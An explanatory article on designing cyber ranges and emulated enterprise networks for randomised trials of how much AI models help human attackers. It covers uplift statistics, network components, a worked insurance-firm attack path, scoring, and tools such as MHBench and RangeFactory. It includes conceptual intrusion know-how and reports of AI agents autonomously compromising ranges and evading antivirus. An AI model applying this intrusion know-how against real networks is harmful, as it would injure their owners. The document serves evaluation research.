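# Cyber ranges and emulated enterprise networks for hands-on AI uplift experiments

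## What an AI uplift experiment in a cyber range is

An AI uplift experiment in a cyber range is a controlled trial in which people try to break into a computer network, some with the help of an AI model and some without. The network is a *cyber range*, an isolated network of real operating systems and services built for people to attack or defend. A range that reproduces an organisation's machines, accounts, services and internal boundaries is an *emulated enterprise network*. The researchers compare how often each group reached the goal, and the difference is their estimate of how much the model helped the attackers.

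These trials are a type of human uplift study. The results of such studies increasingly inform decisions about releasing and governing AI models, according to *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who have worked on them in fields including biological risk, software engineering and medicine. The trials are appealing because they measure a person's performance, whereas most tests of hacking ability set problems for the model alone. A high score on those tests doesn't show whether a person of ordinary skill would get further with the model than without it.

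### Uplift and random assignment

*Uplift* is the success rate in the group that works with the model (the *AI arm*) minus the success rate in the group that works without it (the *control arm*). If 20 of 50 people in the AI arm reach the goal (40%) and 12 of 50 in the control arm do (24%), the uplift is 16 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the arms are small. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +34 points, so the trial would not rule out that the model made no difference.

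Uplift can be negative, although the word suggests an improvement. In the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices attempted a sequence of laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. This is an uplift of −1.4 percentage points, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the neutral term "treatment effect" because "uplift" implies a positive result. It also criticises AI organisations for using "uplift" to mean different things. OpenAI rarely uses the word, but has used it to mean the change in performance from one version of a model to another.

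The subtraction is only as reliable as the control arm. Each participant has two possible results, $Y(1)$ with the model and $Y(0)$ without it, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. The target is the average of $Y(1)-Y(0)$ over everybody in the trial, but researchers can observe only one of the two results for each person. The control arm has to supply the missing $Y(0)$ values for the AI arm, and the AI arm has to supply the missing $Y(1)$ values for the control arm. They can do so if participants were assigned purely at random, because random assignment is unrelated to skill, patience or experience with AI. The arms then differ systematically only in access to the model.

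That guarantee is lost when participants choose their own group. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), a study of people defending a simulated network, has a mild form of this problem. Workers on an online labour platform accepted a listing for one of two versions of a game and played that version, so a difference in results between the versions could partly reflect who chose which. In an AI trial the effect could be much larger, because the people who would volunteer for the AI arm probably already use these tools well.

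Random assignment can produce unbalanced groups when the groups are small, and five extra professionals in one arm of 50 would matter a good deal. To reduce the imbalance, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes measuring participants' expertise and familiarity with AI beforehand, sorting them into bands, and randomising within each band.

Researchers then have to count everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to, even people who never used the model. Suppose that 10 of the 50 people in the AI arm gave up in the first hour, without reaching the goal or opening the model. Dropping them because the model had no chance to help would leave 20 successes out of 40, or 50%, and raise the uplift from 16 points to 26. But the control arm presumably contains about ten similar people. Researchers can't identify them, because nobody in that arm had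 a model to ignore, so they would stay in the analysis and lower the control arm's success rate.

The standard main result therefore counts every participant in the arm they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterward. This *intention-to-treat* analysis estimates the effect of offering people the model. Dividing the 16 points by the 80% who used the model gives 20 points, an estimate of the effect on those who take up the offer. This assumes that the offer alone changed nothing for the ten who ignored it.

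Leakage can also run in the opposite direction. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, points out that control participants may use commercial AI tools "after hours", whereas the control group in a drug trial cannot easily get the drug. If the model does help, this pushes the measured uplift towards zero. The risk is greater in a trial that sends people home overnight than in one that fits into a single supervised session.

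### The vocabulary of networks and attacks

On a small insurance firm's network, for example, each machine, whether a laptop or a file server, is a *host*. Most hosts in a range are *virtual machines*, which are complete computers implemented in software, each with its own operating system. Many virtual machines can share one physical server. The *hypervisor* is the program that divides the server's processor and memory among them and keeps them separate. A *container* packages an application with the files it needs but shares the core of the underlying operating system. It therefore starts in seconds and uses few computing resources, but a container on a Linux server cannot run Windows.

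The firm divides its network into *subnets*, blocks of addresses with restricted traffic between them, so that a laptop in the sales office has no direct route to the backups. Staff prove who they are with *credentials*, such as passwords or cryptographic keys. A *directory service*, of which Microsoft's Active Directory is the best-known example, holds the central register of accounts, machines and permissions. The other hosts check logins against it, so anyone who controls it controls most of the firm's network.

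The two broad kinds of weakness are misconfigurations and flaws in the software itself. A *misconfiguration* is a setting that leaves an opening even though the software works as its makers intended, such as a shared folder that everybody can read or a forgotten account with administrator rights. An *exploit* is the code or sequence of inputs that takes advantage of a software flaw.

An attacker starts with *initial access*, the first foothold in the network, perhaps an ordinary employee's account on one laptop. A carelessly set permission may let the attacker gain administrator rights on that laptop, which is *privilege escalation*. The attacker may then find a colleague's password on the laptop and use it to log in to the file server in the next subnet. This is *lateral movement*, using one machine to gain control of another. The *objective* is the end state that counts as success, here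 control of the directory service, and an *attack path* is the sequence of weaknesses that leads to it.

Security practitioners have standard names for the stages of an attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses two schemes. Lockheed Martin's Cyberattack Chain has seven stages, which are reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. ATT&CK, a catalogue by the American non-profit MITRE, sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics (the aim of a step, such as initial access) and techniques (the particular method). ATT&CK suits range experiments better because it lists lateral movement as its own tactic, while the seven-stage chain has no separate stage for it. With a shared list of stages, researchers can record where each participant stopped as well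 as who finished. Rodriguez and colleagues emphasise *bottlenecks*, the stages that are significant hurdles for an attacker. A model that helps only with stages people can already complete may add very little to what they can achieve overall.

### Ranges, puzzles, simulations and live networks

Hacking skill is usually tested with a puzzle called *capture the flag*. In its simplest form, the player connects to one vulnerable server and scores points by finding a string of text (the flag) that the puzzle's maker has hidden there. Ghanem (2025) acknowledges the advantages of these puzzles in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the work of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI models. A program can grade the puzzles by comparing two strings, and public contests provide records of how long human players took.

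His objections concern the environment around the flag. Even the larger puzzles are at most a handful of containers on a flat network, where every container can reach every other and a quick scan shows the player most of what is there. Nearly all of them run Linux, and they have few false leads and rarely any realistic monitoring. They also leave out much of the patient reconnaissance that fills a real intrusion, because contest players would find it boring. AISI responded by running virtual machines under a hypervisor instead of containers, mainly because containers made it hard to include other operating systems and realistic defensive monitoring.

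The boundary between a puzzle and a range is not sharp. Ghanem accepts that one could fix any single shortcoming of a puzzle, and a puzzle with enough fixes is a range. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a set of tests for AI agents, makes about the same distinction. Its range exercises require privilege escalation and lateral movement across connected systems, while its puzzles are discrete challenges.

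A mathematical simulation is further removed from real machines. In *Bounded Reasoning*, 80 people each played 40 rounds against a program trained by trial and error. In each round they chose one node to protect on an attack graph, a diagram of a network and the moves open to an attacker. Researchers can run such a game cheaply and know every possible move in it, so it is well suited to studying how people make choices. But whether a move works depends on the game's rules, while on a real machine a command may fail for some obscure reason. Explaining such failures is one of the more obvious ways a chatbot could help a beginner, and a simulation leaves out that kind of help unless its designer includes it.

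A live corporate network is realistic but makes a poor experiment, because one participant's changes remain when the next one starts, and a mistake can damage systems that people rely on. Live networks suit exercises such as the one in AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, where staff spent two weeks testing whether models could find weak settings in the institute's own cloud environment. They wanted to learn what the models could do for defenders, which didn't require a second, identical cloud for a control arm.

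A range lets researchers test whether AI helps a person link steps across machines, from initial access to the objective. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a report on an Anthropic model, even expert-level puzzles test specific skills in isolation, while real attacks chain dozens of steps across many hosts. The institute's own corporate range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps.

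Uplift measured on puzzles for separate steps is a poor guide to uplift over a whole attack path. Suppose a path has ten steps, and people in the control arm get past each one 80% of the time and people in the AI arm 90%. A puzzle built on any single step would show an uplift of 10 points. If the steps were independent, the chance of finishing the path would be $0.8^{10}$, about 11%, in the control arm and $0.9^{10}$, about 35%, in the AI arm, an uplift of 24 points. Independence is also a generous assumption, because somebody who misreads the layout of the network early on will probably go wrong several times for the same reason.

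The calculation also omits the work of deciding what to do next, which players mostly don't have to do in a puzzle because they are told where the problem is. Testing with separate puzzles would therefore miss the harm from a model that improves every individual step but leads a beginner to spend three hours on a wrong approach. It would also miss the value of a model that is mediocre at each step but keeps track of which password was found on which machine.

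### Which studies exist

As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have randomly assigned people to attack a full multi-host range with or without AI. The closest studies have either random assignment or a full range, but not both. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for AISI, in which 157 people attempted challenges that included three end-to-end attack chains. The trial had an AI arm and a control arm, but RAND's follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), describes the challenges as capture-the-flag.

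GAMBiT, a project on attackers' cognitive biases, used a cyber range but had no AI arm. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that gave each skilled attacker a separate network of about 40 virtual machines and varied the psychological traps in it, not access to a model. IARPA (2025), the research agency of the US intelligence services, adds that participants in the third experiment received credentials for initial access. Guarino, Kelle and colleagues (2025) developed testbeds for five more studies that put human attackers into realistic networks, which they describe in *Challenges and Solutions in Using Virtual Testbeds to Study Hacker Cognitive Constraints*.

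AI agents have also attacked ranges alone in many tests. AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed both of the institute's ranges, The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and an industrial range called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. These runs have no human participants and no control arm, so they don't measure uplift. But they change what one would expect an uplift trial to find, because if an agent can finish the range by itself, the AI arm's success depends largely on whether participants can get the agent running, keep it within the model's safeguards and notice when it has stalled.

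The missing trial may have been run but not published. In the summer of 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed researchers about 16 studies, 15 of them randomised. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16, for proprietary or security reasons. An uplift trial in a realistic corporate network would be a strong candidate for being withheld for the same reasons. In February 2025, Ghanem listed human studies among the uses that AISI had in mind for its ranges.

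## The parts of an emulated enterprise network

Each part of an emulated enterprise network is there to make participants use a skill that a real intrusion requires. If a part is missing, nobody in either arm has to use that skill, and the trial can't show whether a model would have helped with it.

Two projects from 2026 show how much these choices vary. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides eight ranges, with 156 hosts in total, that anyone can download. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. Both projects tested AI agents working alone, but a person attacking the same machines would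 face the same obstacles.

### Hosts, subnets and accounts

Ghanem wanted AISI's ranges to mix operating systems, because a test that runs only on Linux servers misrepresents the networks attackers target. He called Windows essential and also mentioned the real-time systems that control machinery. On a mixed network, participants who know one system have to adapt their methods to another, where the commands, permissions and password locations differ. Adapting mostly requires recalling these details, so a chatbot could plausibly help a lot, and an all-Linux range wouldn't measure that help.

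A Windows host in a range can still be easier to attack than one in an office. Help Net Security reports that AISI turned off several Windows protections in Zero Energy because they worked badly with nested virtualisation (virtual machines running inside other virtual machines). One of them was Credential Guard, which protects login secrets even from an administrator. An attacker can therefore steal credentials from such a host more easily than at a firm that leaves the protections on.

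Ghanem's second requirement was a network that isn't flat, with firewalls (devices or programs that block traffic by rule) between groups of hosts. An attacker then has to find a machine that can reach the next subnet, take control of it and relay traffic through it. This is called *pivoting*, and a flat network doesn't require it. Liu and colleagues gave each of their ranges three to seven networks and restricted the routes between them, so that an agent couldn't simply scan every host. They also tried giving the agents a map of the internal network, but several agents gained little from it because they still had to establish the pivots and link the steps.

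A faulty network boundary can change the task being tested. In Zero Energy, the attacker was supposed to compromise some outward-facing hosts before reaching the protected ones, but an error in the router's settings let the models skip that stage by making their connections look internal. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that the models "unintentionally started the evaluation from a position of assumed compromise", although they still had no login credentials. AISI plans to test outside and inside starts separately in the next version. The same error in a human trial would be hard to deal with afterwards, because if the AI arm noticed the gap more often than the control arm, part of the measured uplift would come from an unintended shortcut.

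A directory service makes a stolen password useful on more than one machine. Participants have to work out which accounts have rights where, and which account to target next. Zero Energy has three separate Active Directory installations, for its corporate, management and research networks. Administrators also have a dedicated workstation, so taking over an ordinary office account doesn't lead directly to the research machines. Without a directory, each host keeps its own accounts, and the break-ins are separate except where the designer has left passwords for participants to find. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't test attacks on Windows domains, which are groups of machines under one directory. Participants in their ranges can benefit from reusing a credential, but not from working out how permissions are structured across a whole firm. Even Zero Energy differs from most organisations,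 because its directories run entirely on the company's own servers, while most organisations now rely on cloud services to check identities.

### Applications and planted weaknesses

Business applications such as wikis, code repositories and accounting systems contain written information from staff, which attackers read. Liu and colleagues describe a task that none of their agents solved when given only the entry point. The agents broke into a company wiki with little trouble. They were then meant to recover credentials from it, log in as a reader, find a password for the code repository and study the source code there for a flaw in another application. They didn't search the wiki systematically, so they missed the later steps. An empty wiki would have concealed this failure.

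The credentials and misconfigurations that connect the machines are the hardest part to design well. Some tools generate ranges automatically by combining weaknesses from a stock in different ways. Ghanem argues that this rarely produces a coherent story. In his example, a suspicious-looking PDF on one machine reveals something about the architecture elsewhere in the network, which is very difficult to arrange unless somebody designs the network as a whole. Clues like this test whether participants remember what they have seen and connect it with what they find later, which they don't need to do if every host has its own self-contained weakness.

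Designers can record these connections as an attack tree, a diagram of what must be true before each step can work. *CyScenarioBench*, a set of tests by the AI security company Irregular, uses such trees to record the preconditions and dependencies of every step. Irregular says models commonly manage individual tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or recover from their own errors.

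A range doesn't have to contain a planted path. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has no deliberate route to compromise, yet GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. Participants in such a network can't guess what the designer had in mind, which practised puzzle players are good at doing. For a trial with people, though, a planted path seems the better choice, because researchers know that at least one solution exists and can decide in advance what evidence each stage should leave. Without a known path, if both arms fail completely, researchers can't easily tell whether the participants lacked skill or the network had no way in that a person could find in the time.

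### Users, decoys and monitoring

Scripts can imitate the activity of a real network by logging in each morning, opening documents and sending email. Participants have to sift through this traffic, but it also makes their own connections less conspicuous than they would be on a silent network. Scripts can't reproduce everything real staff do that helps an attacker. Ghanem said in 2025 that AISI's ranges gave the attacker initial access because there are many ways to get it, and that they didn't evaluate whether the attacker could exploit users inside the network. Zero Energy has no real users either. A trial on such a range doesn't measure deception of employees, or any uplift from a model that writes convincing messages.

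Most machines in a real network are of no use to an intruder. Liu and colleagues reproduced this with decoys, which are hosts that play no part in the attack path. Decoys make up 113 of the 156 hosts across their ranges, and in one range only 3 of the 18 hosts are on the path. An attacker choosing at random there would pick a useful host one time in six, rather than every time as in a range without decoys. The agents wasted many steps on hosts with no exploitable weakness, whereas an experienced tester ranks hosts by the services they expose, the credentials they may hold and what they are likely to lead to.

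Ghanem goes further and wants substantial false leads, because attackers of a corporate network may link several weaknesses together and find that they lead nowhere. He criticizes training ranges for often offering so few possible actions that the learner is never confused about what to do. False leads also matter in an uplift trial because a model's bad advice, such as confidently recommending the wrong server, can set participants back only if the range has wrong options to pursue.

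Monitoring makes participants act with restraint. Ghanem said that the ability to avoid a monitoring system was probably the first thing he would check. In some of the ranges that Liu and colleagues built, antivirus software removes suspicious files, or an AI agent defends the network by reacting to repeated failed logins and noisy scans. Others contain *honeypots*, decoy machines used only to attract and expose intruders. The attacking agents coped well with the antivirus software, altering the files it had removed and regaining access, but they repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warnings in the logs. If noisy activity has no consequences in the range, the quickest approach is to try everything at once, and a model that recommends this will look helpful.

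Sperisen and colleagues think that assessments probably need active defenders, but they warn that such assessments are much more complex and expensive to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A cheaper compromise is to record alerts without acting on them. Every participant then faces the same conditions, and researchers can compare how many alerts each arm triggered as well as how many people succeeded.

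### The Last Ones

The Last Ones, AISI's corporate range, combines many of these parts. It has about 20 hosts in four subnets, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The attacker starts with access to the network and works through 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. TechInformed, a trade publication, describes them as a largely sequential chain that begins with reconnaissance and attacks on web applications. The attacker then steals credentials, moves laterally, reverse engineers software (works out how a program functions without its source code), attacks a command-and-control system, compromises the company's software build pipeline and finally removes data from the network.

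Published descriptions of the range's end state differ slightly. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the objective as removing sensitive data from a protected internal database, while The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes the last milestone in AISI's chart as "full network takeover". The two may coincide in this range, but in general an attacker can control a network without finding the right database, or copy the database without controlling much else. Researchers therefore have to choose one end state before a trial starts.

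AI agents, not people assisted by AI, made all the attempts in the table. The figures come from AISI in April 2026, from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May, and from a joint test in July by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Published | Model | Complete attempts | Average step reached, of 32 |
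|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 16 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not stated |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not stated |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | none | 11 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

By July, four closed models had completed the range, the best in 7 of 10 attempts. The range had no active defenders, and the agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

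Average step counts need careful interpretation. Mythos Preview's April average of 22 steps combines three complete runs with seven failed runs that averaged only about 18, a little past halfway. The later steps are also harder, since TechInformed notes that they need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. If an uplift trial scored people by steps completed, five extra steps near the start would count as much as five near the end, although the later gain would be far more impressive.

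### A company of ten machines

A smaller, invented network makes it easier to follow a participant from start to finish. Suppose the small insurance firm has ten machines. The office subnet has a sales laptop, a claims handler's laptop, a reception desktop and a print server. The server subnet has the directory server, a file server, the staff wiki and a server that runs overnight jobs. The finance subnet has the payments server and the finance manager's desktop. The wiki, print server and jobs server run Linux, and the rest run Windows.

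The firewall lets office machines reach the server subnet but not finance. The jobs server is the only machine outside finance that can reach the payments server, because it copies figures across every night. Scripts imitate the staff. The participant starts with the salesperson's ordinary account on the sales laptop and has to get the year-end accounts file from the payments server to a collection machine. The collection machine represents the outside world but is inside the sealed range.

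The important clue is split between two documents, and both are needed. A wiki page about the overnight copying gives the name of the account that does it. An old handover note in a shared folder contains a password, with no indication of what it opens.

| Stage | Class of weakness | Where a participant could stall | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map the network | None | Hears nothing from finance and assumes that nothing is there | Firewall log of connections to the wiki and file server |
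| Find the credential | Folder open to too many staff; password left in a document | Finds the note but never links it to the wiki page | File server log shows the note opened; a later login confirms it |
| Move to the jobs server | Account with more login rights than it needs | Tries the password only on Windows machines | Login record on the jobs server |
| Gain administrator rights there | Careless permission on a scheduled task | Doesn't recognise the permission as a weakness | Marker file in a place only an administrator can write to |
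| Move to the payments server | Stored credential with excessive rights | Tries to connect from the laptop, which the firewall blocks | Login on the payments server from the jobs server |
| Remove the file | No control on outgoing transfers | Copies the wrong file, or can't find a route out | Matching file at the collection machine |

Four machines are not on the path. Three are unremarkable, but the print server runs visibly outdated software with an exploitable flaw. A participant who exploits it gains control of only that server. Beginners may well spend an hour there, because many of them look for old software first.

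The evidence that a participant found the credential is weaker than the rest. A log can show that they opened the note, but not that they noticed the password or understood it. The first successful login confirms that they did, so a participant who understood the password but ran out of time before using it looks the same in the logs as one who skimmed the note and moved on.

Knowing where a person stopped doesn't explain why. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the same problem with agents on The Last Ones, where researchers can't tell from the record of a stalled run whether the model lacked the technical ability for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. With human participants, researchers can also hold a short interview, which would separate a participant who had never heard of scheduled tasks from one who had forgotten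 about the jobs server.

Stage records can also mislead, even with random assignment, when the comparison includes only people who reached a given stage. Suppose that 20 of 50 people in the control arm reach the jobs server and 12 of them get the file, while 35 of 50 in the AI arm reach it and 16 get the file. Among those who reached the server, 60% of the control arm finished and only 46% of the AI arm did, so the model seems harmful in the later stages. But the model may have helped weaker participants reach the server who would never have got there unaided, so the two groups that reached it are no longer comparable. The safe comparison uses all 50 people in each arm at every stage. The AI arm is then ahead both at the jobs server, by 70% to 40%, and at the end, by 32% to 24%.

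A participant may also reach the payments server by a route the designer overlooked, perhaps by taking over the directory server. Liu and colleagues admit that their checks may undercount working alternative paths. A participant who finds one has met the objective and should get full credit for it, even if half the intermediate evidence is missing.

### Proving that a participant succeeded

The simplest proof is a hidden string, as in a capture-the-flag puzzle. The researchers put a random code in the accounts file, and the participant types it into a form. This is easy to grade, but a correct answer shows only that the participant knows the code. A friend could have passed it on, unless each copy of the range has a different code. Getting the code also requires only permission to read one file, which may be much less than control of the server.

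The string that agents must recover doesn't have to be artificial. In Zero Energy, they had to recover the scrambled form of the research domain's administrator password that Windows itself stores. This was as easy to grade as a flag, and getting it was a real step towards controlling the domain's machines. A thief would presumably want the research, though, and Help Net Security reports that AISI acknowledged the goal was narrow.

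A marker file is stronger evidence of control, because the participant has to write something to the compromised host. Its location shows how much control they have. Liu and colleagues check for one marker in a directory that any user can write to and, for tasks that require full control, another in the administrator's own directory. Marker files suit the intermediate stages well. However, real attackers don't leave markers for a grader, so participants have to remember an extra step, and those who forget it will lose credit for work they did.

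Ghanem preferred to look at effects, such as whether the attacker could get the data out or understood the system well enough to make something happen in the world. On an industrial range, testing this might mean emulating the hardware that controls a machine. Locked Shields, a NATO exercise for defenders, used real equipment in 2026. Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* describes a power system with close to 70 physical control devices, in which the teams would see turbines slow down and breakers open.

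For the insurance firm, the effect is that the accounts file arrives at the collection machine, which can compare it with the original. The file's arrival shows that the participant found it, gained the right to read it and discovered a way out of the finance subnet, but it doesn't show which route they took. Liu and colleagues had the same problem with web applications that contained several flaws of one type, because a successful attack didn't show which flaw the agent had used. They solved it by also comparing the address that the agent reported with the one in their reference solution. In the ten-machine network, the login records and the marker file show the route, so it is best to use them to check the stages and the file's arrival to check the objective.

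Scoring by observed effects can fail in more ways than checking a string. If a transfer breaks off at 90% or the collection machine crashes, the participant appears to have failed. With 50 people in each arm, every success the system misses in the AI arm lowers the measured uplift by two percentage points.

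## Building a range, checking that it works, and what it costs

Before participants can attack the ten-machine insurance firm, researchers have to build it. They must choose what to run each host on and where to get the network from, and these two choices determine most of the budget. They must then confirm that a person can get from the sales laptop to the accounts file.

### Containers and virtual machines

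Containers would be the quickest way to build ten hosts, since a Windows virtual machine takes a minute or more to start, and longer if it has to wait for the directory server. Containers also use much less memory. If each virtual machine in a 40-machine range needs 4 gigabytes, one copy of the range takes 160 gigabytes. Running 20 copies at once takes 3,200 gigabytes, which would require thirteen servers with 256 gigabytes each. If the same services ran in containers at half a gigabyte each, all 20 copies would fit on two servers.

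But most of the insurance firm runs Windows, which rules out Linux containers. Windows containers can't join a domain as an ordinary office computer does, so a range where participants attack a directory service needs virtual machines.

Firewalls are another difficulty. Ghanem says that AISI could have kept its containers and approximated firewalls by adding software such as Cilium, which filters traffic between containers. This would not have solved the problems with Windows and monitoring that led the institute to virtual machines. Running a hypervisor directly on powerful physical servers also gave its engineers close control over the network's layout. In a range built this way, the firewall can be a virtual machine running the same product a company would buy, including its login page and faults.

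Virtual machines also isolate participants from each other more strongly than containers do. All containers on a server share a kernel, the core of the operating system, so a participant who exploits a flaw in it may take over the server and every other container on it, including other people's copies of the range. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, so the participant would also have to break the hypervisor, which is much harder. Isolation matters more in a range than in ordinary hosting because participants spend their time trying to gain extra rights on deliberately vulnerable machines. A breakout would also spoil the scoring, and Liu and colleagues don't count markers that an agent places through the container software or the hypervisor.

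Researchers can combine containers and virtual machines. UK AISI's *Inspect Integrations* lists add-ons for Inspect, the institute's testing software, that run tests in containers or in virtual machines under Proxmox, an open-source platform. Proxmox can run both on the same server, so a designer could save resources by putting the Linux hosts in containers and only the Windows hosts in virtual machines. But if every decoy is a container and every host on the attack path is a virtual machine, participants who learn to tell the two apart will know which machines to ignore.

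### Building, renting or borrowing a network

Experts who build a range by hand still write much of it as code. Crate, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's platform, creates virtual machines and the links between them from a written description. Its scripts set up the Windows domain, create users from lists of names and install software (*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, 2026). Ansible, a tool that applies settings to many machines at once, does the rest of the configuration. Operators can then adjust machines manually, save the whole network as a snapshot and restore it between participants. Manual adjustments are convenient, but they may exist only in the snapshot, so anyone who later rebuilds the range from its description could get a network without them.

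Building a realistic range takes people who know what a company's network looks like from the inside, and they are scarce. Ghanem thinks few good ranges exist partly because these people are busy defending real networks, which he says is probably a good thing. Even companies rarely keep a faithful test copy of their own systems, since their engineers would rather spend the time securing the real ones. The British government has bought in this expertise. Stotles' *WP 1*, a copy of a procurement notice, asks a supplier to design and build realistic enterprise networks that work with Inspect, along with the tasks an AI agent would have to complete in an end-to-end attack.

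Renting a range avoids the wait to build one. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios, with hosting, support and as many simultaneous copies as a customer needs. The company bases the scenarios on attack paths its staff have used in clients' networks, and AISI credits it with helping to design and build the institute's own ranges. All this comes from a sales page, but the offer would suit a research group without network engineers. Before signing, the group should settle matters such as whether it gets the raw logs and whether the company will leave the range unchanged until the trial ends, since patching even one host midway would give later participants a different network to attack.

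Public labs are free to download. The best known for Windows is GOAD (Game of Active Directory), which has five virtual machines in three domains across two forests (sets of domains that share one overall directory). In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the environments that researchers use to test automated attackers and consider GOAD the closest to a real company's directory. It would save a builder weeks of work on accounts and permissions. The builder could then add a firewall, a wiki, decoys and a fictional company around it. However, its solutions are public, so the model under test may have been trained on them.

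### MHBench, a set of networks made from code

Generating networks automatically is useful when researchers want many different ones. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) describe MHBench, a set of 40 emulated networks with 22 to 50 hosts each. They designed ten by hand and generated the other 30 with a program. Python and Ansible code sets up all 40 on OpenStack, open-source software for running a private cloud. The code is public, so another laboratory can recreate the same networks.

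The generator first creates two to four subnets, makes one of them outward-facing, and connects them at random. It puts 7 to 15 hosts in each subnet and marks 30% of the hosts on the inner subnets as goals. It then lays a path from the attacker to each goal. For each move between machines, it picks a flawed service or a misconfiguration, such as a password in a plain text file. For each privilege escalation, it picks a suitable flaw. A separate program then checks that each goal has a valid path.

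This produces variety with little effort, but the networks are simpler than those a person would design. Any two connected subnets can exchange all traffic in both directions, so the generator would never produce the insurance firm's arrangement, in which only one server in the next subnet can reach the payments server and participants have to work out which one.

One of the hand-designed networks recreates the 2017 breach of the American credit agency Equifax, based on a congressional report. Two web servers run the same flawed software as Equifax did, and a file on one of them holds the credentials for 48 databases. The network has 50 hosts, but a participant who has extracted the data from one database knows how to do the same with the other 47. The number of hosts is therefore a poor guide to how much skill a range requires. Singer and colleagues also acknowledge that they could only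 make a best effort at realism, because companies keep network details confidential.

Incalmo is the attack system built alongside MHBench. A language model chooses broad tasks, such as scanning a subnet or moving to a particular host, and other programs carry out the commands. In 37 of the 40 networks, Incalmo with Anthropic's Sonnet 4 reached at least one goal in at least one of five attempts. The same model issuing ordinary commands did so in only three networks.

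These attacks also give range builders a test of the networks. They provide evidence that at least one goal was reachable in 37 of the networks, but Incalmo captured every goal in only nine. The three failures probably weren't caused by faults in the networks. Those networks required scans from both outside and inside, and Incalmo didn't seem to account for the possibility that the two could give different results. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model time, so a research group could afford to repeat such a test after every change to its range.

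### RangeFactory, step by step

Most generators need an expert to specify in advance which weaknesses can follow which. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates that step too. It uses AI agents to combine separately packaged programs with publicly known flaws into networks in which an attacker must compromise three machines in sequence.

An agent first attacks each vulnerable component in isolation, using public material on the flaw, and a separate program checks whether the agent reached a hidden goal. Of 257 candidates, 239 became usable components. The other 18 had missing files or didn't behave reliably.

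The system then records what each attack needs and what it grants. An attack may need a route to a particular service, for example, or an account on it. It can grant six types of ability: running commands, reading files, writing files, making connections from the host's position in the network, obtaining a credential, and logging in with one. A second agent tests these abilities from the compromised host, and those it only infers don't count. To show that an attacker can make connections from the host, for instance, the agent makes the host contact a chosen address.

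The third step joins compatible components. The system uses templates of a company network with an outward-facing tier, an application tier and a data tier, each with one slot for a vulnerable component. A program fills the slots in order and rejects any component whose requirements the attacker couldn't yet meet. For example, a flaw that only lets the attacker read files can't lead to an attack that requires running commands on that machine. The program examined 23,789 proposals and kept 1,840, rejecting 92.3% of them before starting any network. The 1,840 candidate ranges are 460 attack chains, each in four network sizes.

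Finally, an agent runs the whole chain using the instructions saved from the separate attacks. It must reach a hidden goal on each machine, in order, within 300 turns and one hour. This left 1,148 validated ranges (62.4% of candidates), 287 chains in four sizes each. Starting a candidate and completing its first validation took 16.2 minutes on average. That is 26 minutes of processing per validated range, including the time spent on rejects.

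Jiang and colleagues also compared four ways of joining components, with 200 proposals for each.

| Basis for joining components | Network passed the start-up checks | Agent completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 88.5% | 4.0% |
| Published descriptions of the flaws | 91.0% | 13.5% |
| Tested abilities | 94.0% | 43.5% |
| Tested abilities and known practical needs | 95.0% | 60.0% |

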